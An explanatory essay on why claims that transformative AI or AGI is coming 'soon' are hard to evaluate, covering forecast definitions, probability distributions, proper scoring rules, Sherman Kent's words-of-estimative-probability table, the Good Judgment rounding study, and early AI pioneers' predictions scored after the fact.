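# Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI: why claims that it is coming "soon" are hard to evaluate

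## What a forecast must state before it can be checked

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level: when machines will do most of the intellectual work that people do, for instance, or when they will change the world as deeply as farming and factories did. Researchers have offered such estimates since the 1950s. Governments, investors and AI companies now plan around them, although the estimates lie the better part of a century apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, mention laboratory leaders who expect the event within one to four years. They also quote a survey in which AI researchers gave 2116 as the year by which the automation of all labour becomes as likely as not. (Language models drafted most of the review's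 text; its four authors directed and checked the work.)

Whether anyone can check a forecast is a separate question from whether it is right. Someone who predicted in 2010 that human-level AI would exist by the end of 2015 made a claim that anyone could check, and it was false. If they had said only that it was "not far off", nobody could determine whether they were right, because they would have given no deadline.

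The sentence "AGI is coming soon" lacks four things that a forecast needs before it can be checked. It doesn't specify what a machine would have to do to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it gives no date. It also gives no probability, so a speaker who puts the odds at 15% and one who puts them at 95% can both say it honestly, and listeners will supply their own numbers. Finally, it names no person or written rule to settle whether AGI has arrived.

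A forecast can be checked if it gives, for example, a 40% chance that a single AI system will pass a named examination by 31 December 2032, as reported by the body that runs the examination. The examination may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but in January 2033 people will be able to tell whether one has passed. Forecasters call the written rules for deciding the outcome "resolution criteria". In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that people must be able to evaluate forecast targets without ambiguity. As a successful example, they cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best humans in 1997. Chess has a rating scale, but general machine intelligence, the most common target of AI forecasts,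 had no such metric when Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote.

### Which event, and who decides

In its loosest common use, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and "most or all" allows a wide range of thresholds. Sarma and colleagues collect several versions. The definition in OpenAI's charter is human-level performance or better at most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition and score it as a percentage. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its GPT-5 57%. Some forecasters instead require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and a system might fail to do that for years after it had taken over most paid work.

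A forecast can use several thresholds instead of one. The forum post *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. For example, a one-second AGI needs to beat experts at trivia and at guessing what happens when you push a string, while a one-minute AGI needs to answer questions about a short text. The forecaster can then give a date for each value of t, though somebody still has to choose the tasks.

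Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If a system released in 2027 would remake the economy by 2037 with no further progress, the definition leaves unclear which of those years counts as the arrival date. Sarma and colleagues deal with this by separating when a capability first exists from when it is deployed, and both from when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can therefore both be right. The productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to appear in American manufacturing, but software spreads faster, so that lag is not a reliable guide to the lag for AI.

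The singularity is vaguer still. It is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, though writers define it differently. A close precursor is the statistician I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". "Too fast to foresee" doesn't specify a measurable rate of change, but a forecast could. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a transition gradual if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which economists could check from published statistics.

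The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers, and its definition is the most carefully worded of the four. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "[t]hink feasibility, not adoption." AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, which it defines as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

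AI researchers give dates decades apart for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and for the automation of every occupation, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2042, and the year for a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated was 2098. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports these figures, gives the sample as 1,580 and adds that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 and 2116. One journalist could therefore cite the December 2024 survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo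 human workers by 2042, and another could cite it to report that they don't expect this until 2098.

Someone still has to judge whether a system meets a written definition, and judges can disagree. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI and gave them all the same definition of it, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought that nobody could build it. The survey is small, and I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the respondents disagreed even though they had the same definition and could look at the same AI systems.

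The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley find the idea of being inside the cloud useful, but once the mist closes in, they can argue about whether they are in it yet. Forecasting websites avoid such disputes about AGI by using narrow, concrete criteria. Sarma and colleagues point out that a narrow target is usually easier to reach than the broad idea behind it, which probably makes the dates on these sites earlier.

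### A probability for every date

A forecaster who does not know when something will happen can still state how likely it is by each date. Write F(t) for the probability that the event has happened by time t. F starts low and can only rise or stay level as t moves later. It need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. Here is an invented forecaster's full view of when AGI (on some fixed definition) will arrive:

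| Years from now | Chance of arrival in that period | F, the chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 55% |
| 6 to 10 | 15% (3% a year) | 70% |
| 11 to 30 | 20% (1% a year) | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

A timeline given as one number could be the mode or the median of a forecast. This person's mode, the single most likely year of arrival, is year 2, so they could honestly say "I have a two-year timeline" while giving only a 28% chance of arrival by then. Their median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is year 5.

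In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Koby Lewis (2026) describes first assuming that people meant the mean, or expected value. To calculate a mean, one multiplies each arrival time by its probability and adds up the results. The "never" row makes the total infinite, because 10% of an infinite wait is infinite. Even a 0.1% chance of never would do the same. (If "never" is treated as having no arrival time, the mean is undefined, which is no more helpful.) A forecaster can instead give a conditional mean, the average over only those cases in which AGI does arrive. For the table above, it is about seven and a half years.

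Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, because forecasting sites and surveys usually report it. A forecast can still have a median year if it includes a modest chance that AGI never arrives, but someone who puts that chance at 60% has no median year. The mode depends on how time is divided. Ord illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. If the same distribution is divided into American presidential terms, the most likely term is the next one, at 35%, ahead of the current one, at 28%, even though 2028 falls in the current term.

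Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, a range that no single year can convey. Ord adds that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but that most treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

### Scoring a forecast once the answer is in

Suppose that a forecaster gave an event probability p and the deadline has passed. Let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

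(p − o)²

so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln p if the event occurred, ln(1 − p) if it did not. Here 0 is again perfect, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the first rule to Glenn Brier in 1950 and the second to Good in 1952 (the same I. J. Good). A forecaster who said 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of −0.36 if the event happens, and 0.49 and −1.20 if it does not.

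Both rules are "strictly proper", which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains as follows: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and by no other answer. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If she believes q but announces p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she announces, and it is zero when p = q. If her belief is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 when she announces 70% and 0.30 when she announces 100%. Counting hits and misses gives her no incentive to report her actual belief, because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

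The Brier and log scores treat rare events differently. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the event no chance would get a log score of minus infinity. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) attributes the contrast to the Brier score's use of absolute differences, and suggests using the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) shows that the sum of a forecaster's log scores over independent events is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes.

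Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose seven of ten events happen. Anna gave each event 70%, so she is calibrated, and her average scores are 0.21 (Brier) and −0.61 (log). Ben gave each event 90%, and his more confident forecasts scored worse, at 0.25 and −0.76. Carla gave 95% to the seven that happened and 5% to the three that did not. Her Brier score of 0.0025 is much better than Anna's because she told the events apart. Ten events are also too few to tell Anna's judgement from luck. If each event really has a 70% chance and they are independent, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, so a much longer record is needed.

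### Grading a forecast that is still open

AGI forecasts mostly have deadlines decades away. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a panel of experts ranked the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among the field's top priorities. Medical statisticians have long had the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their solution carries over. If the event has not occurred by time t, the forecaster scores

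ln(1 − F(t)),

the log of the probability she gave to its not having happened yet. If it does occur, she scores the log of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that she gave to the moment when it occurred. Rindt and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this rule is proper, and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reaches a similar result. Not every familiar score survives the move to unfinished data. Rindt and colleagues show that a common version of the Brier score, averaged over time, does not; Jonkers (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, constructs one that does, provided that the end of observation has nothing to do with when the event would have come. A grading date fixed in advance meets that condition.

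Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by today, another gave 5%, and it has not arrived by the definition they agreed on. The first gets a log score of ln 0.5 = −0.69 and the second gets ln 0.95 = −0.05. The second is only modestly ahead, having given the actual outcome 1.9 times the probability that the first did. A reader who initially trusted them equally should now put about 66% on the second being the better guide. If AGI had arrived, the first would have given the outcome ten times the probability that the second did. AGI's failure to arrive by the forecast date is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance, and much weaker evidence against one who gave it 10%.

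These scores are cumulative. The forecaster in the table scores ln 0.72 = −0.33 if the event has not happened after two years and ln 0.45 = −0.80 if it has not happened after five. The five-year score already includes the two-year score, so adding them would penalize the forecaster twice for the first two years.

"Soon" gives no value of F for the formula. If it meant a 90% chance within five years, five years without AGI would score −2.30. If it meant 10%, the score would be −0.11. The speaker can claim the second meaning afterwards, and nobody can prove that they meant the first. A median alone is more informative but still leaves a wide range of possible scores. "50% by 2047" implies only that the chance by 2030 is between 0 and 50%, so if AGI has not arrived by 2030, the score could be anywhere from −0.69 to 0. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed also gave a 10% chance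 of HLMI by 2027, which can be graded sooner.

As long as AGI has not arrived, a forecaster who gave it no chance gets the best possible logarithmic score, ln 1 = 0, whether their reasons were good or bad.

Anna's calibration could be checked only because she had forecast ten events, whereas AGI will arrive once, if it arrives. Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem: no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so nobody can show calibration on it directly. Forecasters can instead build a record on shorter-term questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a certain test by next year. Someone may be well calibrated on those questions and poorly calibrated on a distant, loosely defined event, but a good record on them is still a better reason to listen to a forecaster than no record. AI researchers understand AI but have no special training in forecasting, while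 practised forecasters lack the researchers' knowledge of AI, and there is no evidence yet on how to weigh one group's forecasts against the other's.

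## What "soon" and "likely" mean to those who hear them

In early 1961 the CIA was preparing to land a force of exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, assessed the plan and wrote to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, on 3 February that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts the rest from Peter Wyden's 1979 history. The Chiefs had agreed among themselves that the odds were about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said that he and his colleagues had expected people to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". President John F. Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. The landing at the Bay of Pigs that April failed.

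About sixty years later, a group of professionals at a forecasting workshop heard what the Chiefs had told Kennedy and put a number on it. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice what the Chiefs had meant. (A workshop is not a random sample, so the spread is more interesting than the median.)

The invasion can't be blamed on two words alone. The memorandum assessed an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad, and it warned that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without either, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy and his closest advisers discussed the evaluation on 8 February. Gray also gave his explanation after the invasion had failed, when it was more comfortable to have meant "not too good", and the memorandum's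 conclusions contain no percentage to confirm that he meant it.

### Kent's table of words and odds

American intelligence analysts had run into the same trouble ten years earlier. Sherman Kent sat on the board that oversaw National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments that the agencies write for policymakers. In March 1951, one estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds, as had his staff. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

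Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, decided to tie phrases to odds. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each a number, but concluded that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support and that readers would not notice them anyway. For their second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five grades:

| Phrase | Chance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
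| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

The ranges leave gaps, so no phrase covers a 15% chance. Kent reserved "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds the analysts could not estimate.

The table never became standard, and Kent gives several reasons. Some of the people who most needed it ignored it, others laughed at it, and Foster soon left. Colleagues whom Kent calls "poets" objected on principle. They thought a writer on such speculative matters could convey only a general impression, and that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended number however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it.

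Fixed scales were also hard to maintain in practice. Synonyms kept appearing ("we believe" and "we estimate" both came to count as "probable"), and no drafter could forbid the director of central intelligence to add a new phrase at the final meeting. Even the analysts who liked fixed scales used different ones. When interpreters of aerial photographs thought one function more likely than any other they had considered, they called it "possible", whereas Kent would have called it "probable".

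Kent says in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is a serious matter, but a writer who follows the table and calls it improbable will sound much more dismissive than they intend. The Joint Chiefs had no good phrase for their 30% estimate for the Bay of Pigs. "Probably not" would have sounded like a rejection of the plan, and Kennedy took "a fair chance" as support for it.

The American agencies later adopted official scales. Under guidelines from January 2015, analysts choose among seven grades, and "even chance" means 45% to 55%. But analysts don't always use these grades. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which lists fourteen probability terms but uses none of them in its key judgments. The agencies wrote instead that they had "high confidence" or "moderate confidence". Strictly, confidence describes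 how good an analyst's grounds are. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Readers of the assessment have to guess whether "high confidence" also means "very likely".

### What rounding a forecast costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasters lose when they use a few broad categories instead of numbers. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts, expressed as percentages, by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

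The researchers first calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the score. With three categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which mean only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Because many forecasts concerned the same question, they averaged within each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample.

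The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets. A higher score means a worse forecast. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official categories (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
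| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Better forecasters lost more accuracy from rounding. The 562% is so large because it is a percentage of a very small number. If a superforecaster gives 98% to something that then happens, the Brier score is 0.0004. Two-category rounding changes the 98% to 75% and the score to 0.0625, which is still respectable but 156 times as large. The medians are a better guide to the typical question.

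For most forecasters, seven categories with known boundaries were almost as good as percentages. This partly vindicates Kent, whose table had five categories. The study also gives little support for distinguishing 62% from 64%.

The researchers produced the vague forecasts by rounding numbers, so nobody in the study had to interpret a word. The calculation in effect assumes that the reader knows exactly which category the writer meant, which Kennedy did not. If the Chiefs were right and the plan had a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% would have an expected Brier score of 0.21. Rounding into two categories would turn 30% into 25% and raise the expected score to 0.2125. A reader who took "a fair chance" to mean 60% would have an expected score of 0.30, so the misunderstanding adds thirty-six times as much error as the rounding. The study therefore probably understates how much vague language reduces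 accuracy in practice.

It also covers only short-range forecasts. The volunteers made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, while forecasts of AGI look years or decades ahead.

### Scoring vague text after the fact

The Good Judgment volunteers gave numbers because the tournament required them, but most published forecasts contain none. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to score such forecasts anyway. It draws on fourteen documents about the politics of Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and global terrorism. Nine came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates. In its forecast for Iran in 2006, Stratfor gave a cleric "a fair chance" of winning a seat in an assembly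 and said that the nuclear crisis would "likely" end with Tehran "eventually backing down". An earlier study had found that people take "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%.

The researchers first list every event that a document predicts, keeping close to its wording. Several readers then estimate the probability that the document gives each event, regardless of their own beliefs, and the researchers average the estimates. Other people, who have not seen the document, investigate whether each event happened. Finally, the researchers score the averages as if the author had written them.

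The fourteen documents yielded 237 events. Readers could nearly always infer a probability for an event, and their answers agreed fairly well, although one reader's averaged 71% and another's 62%. It was harder to decide whether an event had happened. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, and 50 events ended up with no verdict. The forecasts were well calibrated for the remaining 187 events, as the share that happened differed from the inferred probability by 11 percentage points on average. For example, readers inferred a probability of about 90% for 51 events, and 41 of those happened.

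The forecasts look poor by another measure. Their average error was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for someone who answered 50% to everything. Lehner and colleagues attribute the high error mostly to what analysts choose to write about. Analysts leave out easy calls and tend to describe what they expect to happen rather than what they don't, so most of the inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated author would have a large average error on forecasts like these.

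The verdicts were also lenient. Lehner and colleagues counted "not sure, but I tend to think that it occurred" as a yes, and one rater's opinion was enough if no other rater disagreed. The estimate on Iraq shows how hard a vague sentence can be to score. It described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took this to mean a 70%, a 30% and a 50% chance that Turkey would do so, and two raters later disagreed about whether it had.

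The score therefore depends partly on how the readers interpreted the text. It measures how well people would have done by relying on that interpretation, which may be what a policymaker wants to know, but it can't establish what the author believed. The researchers also chose the forecast period themselves when a document gave no clear one, and this limitation matters more for AI.

### "AGI soon", said in 2023

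Kent's essay opens with a briefing officer describing a new foreign airfield. The officer says that the other side could extend it and that "sooner or later they probably will". A reader can use Kent's table to turn "probably" into 75%, but the table has no entry for "sooner or later". Friedman and colleagues had no vague dates to study either, because the Good Judgment questions had closing dates.

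Suppose that somebody said in 2023 that AGI was coming soon. One listener might take "soon" to mean two years, another five, and a third, who was thinking of the whole history of technology, twenty. Counting from the end of 2023, the deadlines are the ends of 2025, 2028 and 2043. The listeners might also differ about AGI. A weak definition is the one in the Cybernews poll, which asks a system only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. A strong one is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. In December 2026 the same sentence has six verdicts:

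| "Soon" means | Weak definition | Strong definition |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | True if such a system existed by the end of 2025, otherwise false | False |
| Within 5 years | True if such a system exists now, otherwise open until the end of 2028 | Open until the end of 2028 |
| Within 20 years | True if such a system exists now, otherwise open until the end of 2043 | Open until the end of 2043 |

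The strong column is easy to fill in, because people still do a great deal of work, much of it physical, that no machine can do as well. The answers in the weak column depend on who is judging. Someone who agrees with the Cybernews respondents who said that AGI already existed must also decide when it arrived before filling in the first row.

How bold it is to say "soon" depends heavily on the period the speaker means. The invented forecaster in the earlier table of arrival dates gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving within two years and 55% within five, and the table implies 80% within twenty. If that forecaster had said AGI was coming "soon", listeners could not have told whether the claim had a 28% or an 80% chance of being right by the forecaster's own estimates.

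If AGI arrives in 2027, nearly everyone will agree that a speaker who said in 2023 that it was coming "soon" was right. If it does not, the speaker can still say that it is coming soon, and can repeat this in 2028. No particular year without AGI refutes the claim, because the speaker never named a year. By 2123 nobody would accept that "soon" had been a fair description, but listeners would have had no agreed moment at which to stop believing it. Sceptics can benefit from the same vagueness. Someone who said in 2023 that AGI was "not coming any time soon" could respond to an arrival in 2033 by saying that ten years is not soon.

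Once people know what happened, a defender of the 2023 speaker can choose twenty years and the weak definition, while a critic can choose two years and the strong one, without either being dishonest. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not, in line with what psychologists know about memory and hindsight. Gray's recollection of the Cuban memorandum fits that pattern, though he may have remembered correctly.

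Outsiders may be more reliable. Readers of eleven of Lehner and colleagues' documents could already have known how events turned out, while readers of the other three gave their numbers near the start of the forecast period. If knowing the outcome had biased the first group, their eleven documents should have looked more accurate than the other three, but they did not. The comparison is rough because the documents covered different years, but it suggests a way to handle "AGI soon", which is to ask people with no stake in the answer, at the time of the claim, what date they think the speaker means.

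### In defence of vague forecasts

Many experienced analysts prefer words to numbers, partly because a number can suggest more knowledge than the analyst has. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces US national intelligence estimates, explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a six-in-ten chance from a seven-in-ten chance except the analyst's greater conviction.

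Imprecision does little harm to accuracy on a single question. If the real chance is 70%, forecasting 60% worsens the expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22. Over many questions, though, the Good Judgment volunteers' finer distinctions did contain information. For 42% of the questions, grouping forecasts into even seven categories detectably reduced accuracy. Superforecasters could on average reliably use about eleven categories, as many as Kent had rejected as too fine. This ability did not depend on education or mathematical skill. Volunteers who had received an hour's training in probability made better use of fine distinctions, as did those who worked in teams.

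The study also contains some evidence for the analysts' worry. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts below about 15% or above about 85%, the typical score across the whole pool of forecasters improved slightly, or by 7.5% on the logarithmic score. Many people who said 1% or 99% would have done better to say 7% or 93%.

How far this carries over to AGI is uncertain. Someone who can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance about an election in ten weeks may be unable to do so about machines in 2045. If so, forecasters would have a good reason to use broad categories. A forecaster could claim little knowledge but still commit to a range by saying that the chance of HLMI by the end of 2045 is "somewhere between a third and two thirds". This avoids false precision without resorting to "soon", which has no boundaries at all.

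Another argument is that a warning can be useful without a date. People who live on a geological fault should build strong houses even if no one can predict the decade of the next earthquake. Kent allowed for such warnings by reserving the word "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds were unknown, so that readers would make contingency plans. He added that the word would lose its effect if analysts used it for every trivial possibility. He also complained that when analysts said something was impossible to estimate, officials would not accept the answer and threatened to get their numbers from someone less qualified.

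The rounding study can't refute this argument, because its volunteers gave a number for every question and the researchers measured accuracy, not the quality of decisions. Friedman and colleagues say that better accuracy will not always lead to better decisions. But a warning about AGI usually comes with a request to do something, and what is worth doing depends on the date. A government with two years would have to rely on its existing institutions, whereas one with twenty could train people and build new institutions. Someone who doesn't know the date can honestly warn that AGI may come at any time, but "soon" suggests that they know more than that.

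In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. They point out that governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that officials can learn little from a 20% estimate about whether any particular policy would change the chance of the event.

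This is an argument against relying on one number, but the same authors want planners to decide which specific developments would change their minds. For example, if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes a long wait. Somebody must be able to tell when those things have happened. Planners also have limited money, so they need at least a rough ranking of their scenarios. If they only sort them into likely and unlikely, a 5% risk and a 45% risk fall into the same category, and that kind of sorting reduced the Good Judgment forecasters' accuracy by 31% on average.

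Political forecasters gave Lehner and colleagues a different reason, which concerns the event rather than the odds. "Backing down" conveys something about a government's defeat that a list of treaty terms would miss. "AGI" likewise conveys a general idea that no single test captures. This seems right, but forecasters can keep the ordinary language and add probabilities to it, as Friedman and colleagues recommend. The speaker of 2023 could have said that AGI was coming soon and added that they gave HLMI a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If 2030 ended without it, they would get a Brier score of 0.25 and could no longer claim that they had been thinking of 2043.

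## Predictions of human-level AI before 2012, and an attempt to score them

People who doubt AI timelines often point out that the field's founders wrongly expected thinking machines within a generation. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers had exaggerated what some of the best-known predictions meant.

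### What the founders wrote

The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College usually counts as the start of AI as a field. The organisers wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, according to their proposal, which the magazine Dr. Dobb's reprints in part. In the table, the quotation closest to a forecast in the proposal comes from the AI Newsletter (2006), and the other quotations come from Muehlhauser. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were AI pioneers, and I. J. Good was the statistician who argued that machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

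| Source | Event | Date | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal | "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems | After one summer | "We think" | No threshold, so no verdict |
| Simon, 1957 | Machines handle problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | "in a visible future" | None | No date, so no verdict |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | None | False |
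| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | "may" | Cannot be false |
| Minsky, 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "Within a generation" | "I am convinced" | False if a generation is 25 or 30 years |
| Good, 1965 | Someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine" | "within the twentieth century" | "more probable than not" | Did not happen |

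Simon also predicted in his 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. That was easy to check, and it took forty. His 1960 prediction is harder to interpret. Muehlhauser doubts that it describes anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because Simon also said that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine is able to do, if the machine is more valuable elsewhere. Simon seems to have been predicting what machines would be able to do, and assuming that what they actually did would depend on economics. That is a weaker claim than predicting HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at everything, but it was still false in 1980.

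Minsky may never have made his most famous prediction. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine to match the average person's general intelligence between 1973 and 1978. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article contains errors that make his denial more credible. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", misspells the name of the robot it is about, and claims that the robot could explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", although Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981. Counted from 1970, that range ends in 2370, so it gives little information about when to expect such a machine.

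Good came closest to making a forecast that can be scored. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, and he gave a deadline and a minimum probability. If "more probable than not" meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26 and his log score is −0.71. If it meant 90%, they are 0.81 and −2.30. Good had also given a range in 1959, when he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. This guess applied only if people built such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not, so it will not apply if nobody has built one by 2059.

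Good also pushed his central date back by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970, although the two predictions were not for quite the same event. In 1962 he guessed 1978 as the date for machines that would transform science, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

### Turning 95 statements into dates

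A few famous quotations aren't enough to judge how well people in general predict AI, so the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature systematically. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that said when human-level AI would arrive.

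Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, which he called its median. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's answer. Some people had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligence, and he used their dates without adjustment because the collection had about equal numbers of each.

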